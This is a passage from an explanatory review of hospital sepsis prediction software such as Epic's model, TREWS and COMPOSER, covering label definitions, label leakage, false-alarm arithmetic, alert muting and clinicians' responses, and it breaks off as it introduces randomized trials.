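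Other choices matter more, and three studies that all call their label Sepsis-3 made them differently. Wong and colleagues required two doses of antibiotics. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* required 72 consecutive hours of antibiotics, and dated onset from the suspicion of infection or the organ failure, whichever came first. *FedSepsis* dated onset from the latest point at which a patient satisfied both. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* found that small differences of this kind can greatly change a model's measured accuracy.

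The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases consistently across hospitals after the fact, so it can use information that clinicians don't yet have at the bedside, such as how long the antibiotics eventually lasted. Its signs of organ dysfunction include a doubling of creatinine and a new need for a ventilator or for drugs that raise blood pressure.

### How often the labels disagree

Billing codes are the least reliable of these labels. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis*, a systematic review, covered 38 code-based definitions and found sensitivities from 6% to 82%. The median PPV was 50%, so about half of the patients identified by a typical set of codes did not have sepsis by the reference standard. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* cites an American comparison in which explicit codes identified only 32% of Sepsis-3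 cases, and adding implicit codes raised that to 66%.

The choice of codes also changes how common and how deadly sepsis appears. In German data, *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies* put the yearly rate at 231 to 1,006 cases per 100,000 adults, depending on the codes. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* found that 29% of patients with one narrow set of sepsis codes died within 30 days, compared with 16% of patients who met Sepsis-3 when reviewers read their records. The narrow codes picked out sicker patients, so a model trained on them learns mostly from severe cases, which doctors need the least help to notice.

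Codes miss cases partly because they depend on what the doctor wrote. If the notes name only the infection, or say "SIRS" instead of "sepsis", the coder may not record sepsis. Payment incentives, however, encourage hospitals to code sepsis more often. The CDC notes that sepsis coding rose over a decade while codes for the most common underlying infections held steady or fell, and it attributes part of this to higher payments for sepsis.

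Sepsis labels built from clinical data also identify different patients. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, 10,175 patients met Sepsis-3, but only 52% of them also met the Adult Sepsis Event criteria. Much of the gap arises because the Adult Sepsis Event criteria require four days of antibiotics, and many patients had a culture but a shorter course.

Dutta and colleagues tested how the definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance. They compared the same scores from Epic's second model (v2), for the same encounters at Mass General Brigham, against three sepsis labels.

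| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1-based | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset, hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC among patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Median lead time, hours | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

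Epic could truthfully report an AUROC of either 0.94 or 0.85 for these scores, depending on the definition of sepsis. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but not the best PPV, because it yields fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3.

v2 ranked patients best when sepsis was defined by SEP-1, even though the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. One likely reason is that SEP-1 requires abnormal vital signs, which the model uses as inputs. SEP-1 also puts onset later than the other definitions do, so more data has accumulated by then.

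A hospital's model may predict Sepsis-3, while Medicare pays the hospital partly according to SEP-1 and a proposed national measure of sepsis deaths is based on the Adult Sepsis Event. A model can perform well on one of these and less well on another.

### One patient under each label

An invented patient shows where the disagreements come from. A 64-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a kidney infection.

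| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | She arrives with a temperature of 38.6 °C and a pulse of 104, which meets two SIRS criteria |
| 8:45 | A doctor orders a lactate test, which comes back normal |
| 9:30 | A nurse draws blood cultures |
| 10:00 | She gets her first dose of antibiotics |
| 11:00 | Her score crosses the threshold and the software sends an alert |
| 13:30 | Her creatinine comes back at 2.1 mg/dL, up from her usual 0.9, which adds 2 points to her SOFA score |
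| Day 3 | She gets her last dose of antibiotics |
| Day 6 | She goes home, and the hospital bills for a kidney infection and acute kidney injury |

Whether the 11:00 alert was any good depends on the label:

| Label | Onset of sepsis | The alert counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit billing codes | No sepsis | False |
| Implicit billing codes, with onset at the first intervention | 8:45 | 2¼ hours late |
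| Sepsis-3, with onset at the first culture or antibiotic | 9:30 | 1½ hours late |
| Sepsis-3, with onset once she meets both parts | 13:30 | 2½ hours early |
| SIRS plus organ failure | 13:30 | 2½ hours early |
| Adult Sepsis Event | No sepsis | False |

The Adult Sepsis Event result depends on a decision her doctors made two days after the alert. If they had continued antibiotics for one more day, she would have counted as a case with onset at 9:30, and the alert would have been late instead of false.

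The alert didn't help even in the two rows where it looks best, because her doctor had been worried since 8:45 and had started treatment an hour before the alert arrived. A study that used either label would still record a correct prediction with two and a half hours of warning.

### How Epic's first model could borrow doctors' suspicions

The first version of Epic's model (v1) had two faults that reinforced each other. The first was its label, which used billing codes to identify sepsis and the time of the clinician's intervention to mark its onset, because the codes don't include a time. Karandeep Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic had in essence built the model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", although clinicians are known to miss cases. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognized would rarely have had a sepsis code, so the model would have learned from them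 as examples of patients without sepsis.

The second fault was the use of antibiotic orders as an input. Together, these faults allow a model to score well without detecting anything new:

1. A doctor examines a feverish patient, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics.
2. The order enters the electronic health record. The model recalculates within 20 minutes, and the score rises because of the order.
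3. The doctor was right. The patient has sepsis, and the hospital bills for it.
4. An evaluator looks up the patient's highest score during the stay, finds it above the threshold and records a correct prediction.

This effect can be strong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950 patients, who have ordinary infections. A "model" that ignores every vital sign and laboratory result and flags anyone with an antibiotic order would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85, which is above the range Epic reported for v1. Before the doctors place their orders, the same rule would flag no one and have an AUROC of 0.5.

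Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the label has leaked into the model's inputs. It's hard to say how much leakage inflated Epic's own figures. If Epic counted only scores from before the clinician intervened, the order that marked the onset could not have raised those scores, but an earlier order, such as one for suspected pneumonia, still could have.

Kamran and colleagues checked v1's scores at Michigan for leakage by discarding every score made after a given kind of order. They excluded patients who already had sepsis on admission. The previous section gave their three main results. The finer cut-offs show which orders mattered most.

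| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Also before any order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before any order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before any blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Also before any lactate or blood culture order | 0.49 |
| Before all four kinds of order | 0.47 |

Removing scores from after a fluid order changed almost nothing, which makes sense because only 29% of the sepsis patients had such an order, typically at about the time they met the criteria. Blood cultures made the most difference of any single order. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect a serious infection, so the order is close to a written record of that suspicion. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says she suspects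 that some of v1's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

The median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and the median culture order 46 minutes before. At Michigan, v1 produced a score every 20 minutes, so cutting off the scores at either order removed only two or three for a typical patient. Some patients lost many more, since a quarter of the antibiotic orders came over 11 hours before the criteria were met. Much of v1's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the short period when doctors had already ordered cultures or antibiotics.

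An AUROC of 0.47 probably makes v1 look somewhat worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and patients observed for longer have more chances to get a high one. Patients with sepsis usually had an order within hours of arriving, which ended their observation early. Patients without sepsis who never had such an order were observed for their whole stay, typically three or four days. This difference would lower any model's AUROC, and it may be why v1's fell below 0.5.

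Lack of information doesn't explain all of v1's loss of accuracy. The simple comparison model, which used no doctors' orders, had the same handicap and lost less accuracy. The v1 model also did worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, even when the researchers compared patients with similar amounts of data in their records. This gap narrowed as the amount of data grew, so lack of information probably accounts for some of it.

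### What the second version fixed

Epic addressed both faults in v2. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, meaning Sepsis-3. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* also show that v2 relied less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it. Epic told Becker's that it had started work on v2 in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared.

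The changes seem to have worked, since v2 lost little accuracy in the four-site study when Wong and colleagues excluded scores generated after clinicians began to suspect sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues also report that v2 still performed well before treatment, but part of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They had already dated Sepsis-3 onset from the first culture or antibiotic, so discarding scores from after a culture or antibiotic order could hardly change the Sepsis-3 result. Discarding scores from after the first lactate order was a more informative check, and it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. That result is still hard to interpret, because the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The two measures would not normally move so far in opposite directions unless the restriction had also changed which patients were in the comparison.

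v2 may still pick up some of what doctors suspect. Its inputs include medications given and procedures done. It also accepts missing laboratory values as they are, without filling in an estimate, so a tree can treat patients with and without a particular result differently. If doctors mostly order a test when they are worried, then having a result at all says something about the patient, whatever the number is. That is an inference from how the model works, and the small drop in the four-site study suggests that the effect is modest.

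Sepsis-3 also has a timing problem, because doctors often want to start treatment well before a patient meets its criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers written descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset.

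People probably think of sepsis sooner when reading a case description in a sepsis survey than when working a busy shift, so the real gap may be smaller than seven hours. But in the four-site study, v2's median lead time before Sepsis-3 onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours. If seven hours is even roughly right, many alerts that count as early would arrive after a good clinician would have wanted to start treatment. A model that predicted when treatment should begin might be more useful, but hospital records don't contain that time.

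### Patients whom nobody treated

Suppose the doctor in the earlier example had blamed the woman's fever on a virus and sent her home at 9:00 without a culture or antibiotics. She might have become dangerously ill that night. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event would still label her visit as one without sepsis, because both infer infection from cultures and antibiotics. SIRS-based labels also depend on someone having known of or suspected an infection. And no coder would add a sepsis code to a visit that ended with a viral diagnosis.

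If v2 had flagged the woman at 8:50, the alert would have been more useful than almost any other that day, but it would have counted as a false alarm in the four-site study. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Leaving untreated cases out of the definition may have little effect on a model's measured PPV and sensitivity. Say a hospital has 100 treated cases of sepsis and 10 untreated ones, and the model flags 300 patients, including 60 of the treated cases and 5 of the untreated. If the hospital counted only treated cases, it would calculate a PPV of 20% (60 out of 300) when the true figure was about 22%, and a sensitivity of 60% when the true figure was about 59%. Yet the five untreated patients are the ones for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

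Training is probably a bigger concern. Each untreated case goes into the training data as an example of a patient without sepsis, so the model learns to give lower scores to similar patients. If doctors tend to miss sepsis in a certain kind of patient, such as older people who don't run a fever, a model trained on the doctors' records will tend to miss it too.

A related bias affects the Adult Sepsis Event even among patients who do get treatment. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* points out that two of its criteria for organ dysfunction, cardiovascular and respiratory, depend on which treatments a patient received. Someone too frail for intensive care, or at a hospital without it, may never be put on a ventilator and so may never meet the respiratory criterion.

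### The case for physician review

Doctors who read the whole record can, in principle, avoid most of these problems. They can recognize sepsis that the treating team missed and exclude patients whose organ failure had another cause. They can also use the written notes, which the automated labels don't use.

Al-Sultani and colleagues describe one such effort, in which a committee of 18 emergency, internal medicine and intensive care specialists labelled 375 emergency visits to train a model. Two experts assessed each case independently, and another joined when they needed a majority. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of v2 on far more encounters, about 250,000. If two doctors each spent ten minutes on every record, labelling them all would take roughly 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

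Doctors also disagree with one another about who has sepsis, though studies differ on how much. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) asked intensive care specialists to classify the patients in the same five case descriptions, and their answers varied widely. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) found almost perfect agreement between physicians on whether intensive care patients were septic, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

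The choice of cases may explain much of the difference. Every patient in Rhee and colleagues' survey had organ dysfunction and a suspected or confirmed infection, so none of the cases was easy. Lindner and colleagues' patients apparently included many who plainly didn't have sepsis. Even so, the physicians in that study agreed only slightly on whether an infection was *suspected*, which is half of the Sepsis-3 definition. Reviewers may therefore agree fairly well on who had sepsis but much less on when someone should have suspected it, and that timing matters most for an early warning model.

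Chart reviewers also depend partly on what the original doctors wrote and ordered. In *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, a German study of under-coding, the physicians reviewing charts could not see the billing data, but they could see codes that appeared in the medical documentation. A reviewer who sees that the treating team wrote "sepsis" may well be more likely to agree. If the team never ordered a lactate test or a culture, the reviewer has no results from those tests to consider.

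Experts can instead confirm cases as they happen. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a hospital sepsis unit that checked each suspected case within hours and dated it from confirmation. This gives a trustworthy diagnosis while the evidence is fresh. But the unit saw only patients already flagged by one of six detection routes, so a patient missed by all six was counted as not having sepsis. The label also shares a weakness with v1's, because the time it records is when sepsis was recognized.

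Most hospitals can realistically label the bulk of their records automatically and have doctors check a sample. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 records to confirm that their data queries and definitions worked. A sample of that size can catch a coding error but is far too small to find untreated sepsis. A random sample would have to be very large to do so. If 1 in 500 untreated patients had sepsis that everyone missed, a review of 1,000 charts would find about two. Reviewing patients whom the model flagged and nobody treated would take much less work, since that group is smaller and missed cases should be more common in it. Such a review would show how many of the model's apparent false alarms were really missed sepsis, but it could not find patients whom both the doctors and the model overlooked.

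## Why do the alerts produce so many false alarms, and how do clinicians respond?

Most sepsis alerts are false because few of the patients the software scores have sepsis. If a hospital sees 29 patients without sepsis for every one with it, a model that wrongly flags one in ten of the patients without sepsis raises about three false alarms for each real case. More accurate models reduce the problem, but they would have to be far more accurate than today's to eliminate it.

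### The arithmetic of an uncommon condition

Three numbers determine PPV: the model's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of sepsis, meaning the share of visits that involve it. Patients whom the model flags correctly make up sensitivity × prevalence of all visits. Patients whom it flags wrongly make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), so:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

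Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second model (v2) at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, in the Boston area. At a threshold of 25, it had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 3.3% of hospitalizations involved sepsis. In 1,000 such visits, the counts would be:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

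PPV is therefore about 14.5%, or six false alarms for every correct one.

For half of the flagged patients to have sepsis, the model could wrongly flag only about 20 of the 967 patients without it, a specificity of about 98%. Raising the threshold would not be enough, because the model would also have to keep catching 62% of cases.

The same calculation in odds shows how much an alert should raise a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. Before any alert, the odds of sepsis are 33 to 967, or about 1 to 29. An alert multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.62 ÷ 0.124 = 5, so they become about 1 to 6. That increase may well justify a quick look at the patient, but it is a poor reason to start antibiotics without one.

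Prevalence doesn't fully explain the false alarms. At Tufts, alerts were right less often for patients over 69 than for those under 34 (a PPV of 13.7% against 22.9%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%). Specificity was 68% in the older group and 99% in the younger one, perhaps because many older patients have abnormal vital signs and blood results for other reasons. The model flagged about a third of patients over 69. This age group accounted for a quarter of hospitalizations but roughly three fifths of the false alarms, so staff who mostly look after older people would see a much higher rate of false alarms than the hospital's average suggests.

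### Counting visits or counting scores

The 14.5% comes from an encounter-level evaluation, which judges the model once per hospital visit. Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the same scores at the prediction level and got very different results.

| | Encounter-level | Prediction-level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The data covered 31,951 hospitalizations and emergency visits between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. The model ran in silent mode.

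The encounter-level figures use each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The prediction-level figures use hourly checks of each stay, starting two hours after admission. Each check compares the highest score from the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the alert threshold at hours 5, 20 and 36 after admission, and sepsis begins at hour 40. The encounter-level method counts one correct prediction because the score was high at hour 36. It leaves out the alerts at hours 5 and 20, although a nurse would have had to respond to both. The prediction-level method counts those two as false alarms. If a patient never develops sepsis but their score crosses the threshold six times in four days, the encounter-level method counts one false alarm and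 the prediction-level method counts at least six.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the encounter-level method overstates a model's performance in several ways. It selects a sepsis patient's score using the time sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows. It measures sensitivity over eight hours and specificity over a whole stay, so an AUROC that combines them doesn't describe any decision a clinician makes. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

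Length of stay can also bias the result in the other direction, as it may have for v1 at Michigan. Do and colleagues tested their own neural network on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. They followed patients without sepsis until discharge or for seven days, but stopped following patients with sepsis at onset. When they matched the two groups' observation times, the AUROC based on peak scores rose by 0.08. Readers can't tell whether an encounter-level AUROC is too high or too low without knowing how long each group was observed.

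The main problem with the prediction-level method is that its results depend on how far ahead the evaluator looks. In the four-site study, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts per case of sepsis if only cases beginning within 4 hours counted, 21 to 35 if the limit was 12 hours, and only 4 to 8 if sepsis could begin any time later in the stay. With an eight-hour limit, an alert nine hours before onset counts as false, though it might have been useful. The method also counts a score that stays high again at every check, even if staff received only one notification. The 24 false alerts per true one at Tufts are hourly readings of the score, so a nurse would not necessarily have seen 24 pop-ups.

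The Tufts AUROC of 0.62 is also lower than other prediction-level results for v2. The four-site study found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour limit, and Mass General Brigham found 0.84 with an eight-hour limit. Tuttle and colleagues point out that Mass General Brigham had trained the model on its own patients, while Tufts used the version Epic supplies, without local tuning.

How they averaged the results may matter as much. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the model had to distinguish between patients at the same point in their stays. The other teams probably pooled all their scores, which would also raise a model's AUROC if it scored patients higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. At Tufts, 72% of cases began in the first 12 hours. The hourly test is harder, but it is closer to the choice a nurse makes when deciding which of several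 patients on a ward to check first.

Without local tuning, v2 had an encounter-level AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts. This is within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the sites in the four-site study, which had all tuned it. Local tuning may therefore matter less for ranking patients than the earlier results suggested, although nobody ran a tuned version on the Tufts patients for comparison.

The right evaluation depends on how a hospital will use the scores. Encounter-level PPV is the share of patients who ever cross the threshold who will have sepsis. Do and colleagues describe prediction-level PPV as the probability of sepsis in the next few hours if an alert appears now. They think hospitals that choose a model by its encounter-level PPV can overestimate how well it will work in practice. A hospital that plans to interrupt its staff with each alert should take this warning seriously.

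### What happens when hospitals silence repeat alerts

Because the score updates every 15 minutes, a patient whose score stays high could set off dozens of alerts a day. Many hospitals therefore mute the alert for some hours after it fires.

Muting reduces the number of alerts. Do and colleagues set their model to catch 80% of sepsis cases and counted the alarms in Berlin. Each patient without sepsis set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. A four-hour mute cut that to 0.14 an hour, or about three a day. But it also cut alarms for patients with sepsis by a similar proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour, so the ratio between the two groups' alarm rates hardly changed. Wong and colleagues likewise found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce v2's alerts without making them more accurate.

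The Tufts results suggest that muting can also do harm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay, and the mute then blocks useful alerts that would have followed.

Suppose a patient sets off an alert at 1:00 a.m. A nurse checks, finds nothing wrong, and the software mutes further alerts until 9:00. At 5:00 the score rises again, this time because of a developing infection, and sepsis begins at 10:00. The mute cuts the staff's warning from five hours to one at most.

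Alerts are more frequent early on, which makes this more likely. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 2% to 3% later. An eight-hour mute that starts soon after arrival covers much of the period when sepsis usually begins.

Still, 0.53 may overstate the damage from muting. If the simulation treated every muted hour as an hour without a warning, a patient with a correct alert at 5:00 would count as unflagged from 6:00 onwards, even though staff already knew. The Tufts and four-site findings are compatible. Muting spares staff many repeat alerts, but most of the remaining alerts are false and some warnings are delayed. Ending the mute early if the score rose sharply might avoid some of the delay, but neither team tested this.

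*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology* describes how Duke University Hospital's system, Sepsis Watch, at first included a 12-hour "snooze" that hid a patient from the screen. The Duke team removed it in the next version so that nurses could see every patient at all times.

Elsewhere, muting an alert depends on a step that staff may not know about. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit in Michigan where the alert kept returning unless the nurse filled in a screening form correctly. The unit got more than twice as many alerts as it wanted, and routine breathing treatments triggered about 15% of them. Many alerts arrived after staff had identified severe sepsis.

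### How clinicians respond

Clinicians respond to alerts from some systems far more often than others. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians typically respond to 6% to 45% of alerts from systems like these, unless a hospital assigns dedicated staff. With TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, clinicians at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts over two years, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

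To find out why, Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of those hospitals, a 285-bed community hospital. TREWS had replaced a pop-up alert based on the SIRS criteria, and all 20 preferred TREWS. One doctor called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after the doctor had indicated that the patient did not have sepsis.

Few of the clinicians understood how TREWS worked, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed cut-offs, but this didn't seem to bother them. They came to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing from colleagues who used it, and learning how its developers had tested it. They also wanted to be able to check an alert at the bedside. At the hospital's request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. Waiting makes an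 alert easier to believe but gives up some of the early warning a prediction model is supposed to provide.

These results probably show adoption at its best. The hospital had just removed an alert that people disliked, its clinicians had helped to shape the new one, and one researcher lists an affiliation with Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. An evaluation entered on screen also doesn't show that the patient's treatment changed.

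Users of Epic's first model (v1) gave a more mixed account. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five nurses and five resident doctors at the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago. All five people who saw the alert once a day or less liked it, compared with only one of the five who saw it several times a day. Ten interviews are weak evidence, but the pattern would fit with repeated false alarms making clinicians like the alert less.

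The Chicago clinicians said they dismissed alerts that contradicted their own assessment, interrupted urgent work, or concerned patients already being evaluated for sepsis. Some dismissed alerts for patients under another team's care. Alerts after surgery were so predictable that staff found them counterproductive.

Nurses in Chicago were more positive than doctors, and researchers at Duke found the same split. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight rapid response nurses who monitored Sepsis Watch and seven emergency doctors whom the nurses phoned about high-risk patients. The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the doctors had noticed false alarms and missed cases. One doctor complained that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call about an hour later. That complaint fits a problem seen with v1,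 because Sepsis Watch also took treatment decisions as inputs.

The nurses may have trusted the model more partly because the project team had shown them data on its success, while several doctors were still asking for such feedback. Emergency doctors also have less to gain from the model. They told Sandhu and colleagues that they thought about sepsis all the time, and that the model would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with a poor record of treating sepsis.

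At two hospitals, nurses who answered the alerts had to justify them to doctors with little evidence. At Duke, some nurses felt uncomfortable calling a doctor about a patient they had never seen when the record contained little information, so they often waited for more data. Nurses in Chicago struggled to explain why an alert had fired, because the software gave no clear reason and they couldn't reopen the alert after closing it.

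### Is it alert fatigue?

People often infer alert fatigue from the number of alerts rather than from how clinicians respond to them. Tuttle and colleagues write that 24 false alerts for every true one "would likely be unsustainable in routine clinical care". They may be right, but v2 was running silently at Tufts, so no clinician had seen its alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers slightly more direct evidence, because it reports nurses' complaints of too many alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic alongside the alert counts, but the complaints don't show that anyone had begun to ignore the alerts.

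*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Penn State hospital in 2022 about a SIRS-based pop-up that appeared whenever they opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 62.5% said it fired too often and caused alert fatigue, and 45% didn't know how to suppress it. Among the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, three quarters said the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69% said the tools flagged patients already receiving treatment.

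Only 92 of the 673 trainees replied, and those annoyed by the alert were probably more likely to reply. The survey was also about a simple rule, not a learned model. But the complaint about alerts for patients already on treatment applies to both. A more accurate model would not fix this problem, because these patients do have sepsis and the alert is still of no use.

Measuring alert fatigue directly would mean following the same staff to see whether they respond less as alerts accumulate. The TREWS records offer some evidence that they do, since clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. The effect may not appear when alerts are few. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments, where each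 nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without giving a response, and their responses stayed much the same over the five-month study.

A high dismissal rate doesn't prove fatigue either. With a PPV of 14.5%, about six in seven alerts are false, so a doctor who checked every flagged patient would still be right to dismiss most alerts. Fatigue becomes dangerous when staff stop checking patients and dismiss true alerts too. To detect this, a hospital has to review the dismissed alerts for patients who turned out to have sepsis and compare busy periods with quiet ones.

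### Ways of delivering an alert

Hospitals can limit the disruption by changing who receives an alert and how. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best, because each study describes one arrangement with one model. TREWS flagged under 7% of hospital encounters, about half the share that v2 flagged at Tufts, so its high response rate could come from its design, its lower volume of alerts, or both.

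At Duke, the rapid response nurses watched all emergency patients on a tablet and reviewed a patient's chart before calling the doctor. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk. The nurses were supposed to call about all of them, which meant around 21 calls a day in a department with about 200 daily visits.

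This spares bedside staff from pop-ups, but phone calls interrupt them instead. One emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when it brought no new information. Nurses learned to open a call by mentioning something from the patient's chart, to show that they had already reviewed the case. Unlike the software, they could also follow up to make sure that staff completed the tests and treatments. A hospital without a rapid response team would have to pay for new staff to do this.

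In San Diego, the alerts went to the nurses already looking after the patient. Boussina and colleagues explain that an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see a pop-up only after opening the right chart, while nurses open charts far more often. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for about 55% of alerts, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Nurses presumably chose that response for the patients they were most worried about, so the faster treatment may reflect their judgment as much as the alert. COMPOSER also kept the number of alerts low by marking unfamiliar cases as indeterminate, and sending alerts to nurses might not work with v2's false alarm rate.

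Alerts can also go to pharmacists, who can help get antibiotics to the patient quickly. Wong and colleagues cite a randomized trial in an emergency department in which both pharmacists and the treating clinicians received alerts. Such a trial can show whether alerting both groups helps, but not how much the pharmacists contribute.

Some hospitals respond to an alert with a team huddle, in which staff briefly discuss the patient and decide what to do. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* describes pediatric emergency departments where a pop-up told the nurse that a child's score was high and prompted staff to call a huddle. Because the nurse and doctor are both present, the nurse doesn't have to persuade the doctor by telephone, but a huddle takes several people away from other patients. At v2's encounter-level PPV at Tufts, about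 six in seven huddles would be for patients without sepsis, so a quick check by the bedside nurse beforehand would save a lot of time.

Watchlists suit these models better than repeated alerts. A nurse reviewing a list of high-risk patients doesn't need each score to predict sepsis within the next few hours, so the relevant figure is the one Wong and colleagues found over a whole hospital stay, which was four to eight flagged patients for each one who developed sepsis. But a list helps only if someone has time to check it regularly, and a patient who deteriorates between checks may go unnoticed for hours.

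TREWS marks a patient with an icon in the record without interrupting the clinician's work, and 40% of the Penn State trainees who found their tools unhelpful asked for a similar display. Staff can ignore an icon even more easily than a pop-up, but TREWS still got a high response rate at hospitals that had trained their staff and monitored how they used it.

Hospitals can also raise the threshold and accept that the model will miss more cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier rule-based alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. When choosing a cutoff for its replacement, the team accepted a few missed cases so that staff would keep reading the alerts. The new alert caught 76% of cases, just short of the team's goal of 80%, with fewer false positives than they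 had been prepared to accept.

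## Do sepsis alerts save lives?

An accurate sepsis alert saves a life only if staff haven't already recognized the sepsis, someone acts on the alert, and the earlier treatment changes the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 600 of them. For 300 of those, the alert comes before a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Staff treat 200 of the 300 sooner than they otherwise would have, which lowers those patients' risk of death from 15% to 13% and saves four lives. If a better model flagged 800 of the 1,000 and the other proportions stayed the same, it would save about five. If the hospital kept the old model but got staff to treat all 300 patients sooner, it would save six.

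A difference of four deaths per 1,000 patients is also very hard to detect. A study of a few hundred patients can't distinguish it from chance, so most trials measure something more common, such as how quickly patients get antibiotics. Hospitals learn less from this than they need to, because the evidence that an hour's delay in antibiotics matters is weak for most patients.

### The smaller randomized trials

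A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to be covered by the alert or not, so the groups should otherwise be similar. *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis* (Downing, 2019) reports such a trial in 1,123 patients on the general wards of Stanford's hospital. The software used fixed rules to look for signs of severe sepsis. According to Stanford Medicine's *Study of an Electronic Health Record-embedded Severe Sepsis Early Warning Alert*, it was a commercial product that alerted a nurse and a doctor through the electronic health record and paged a second nurse.

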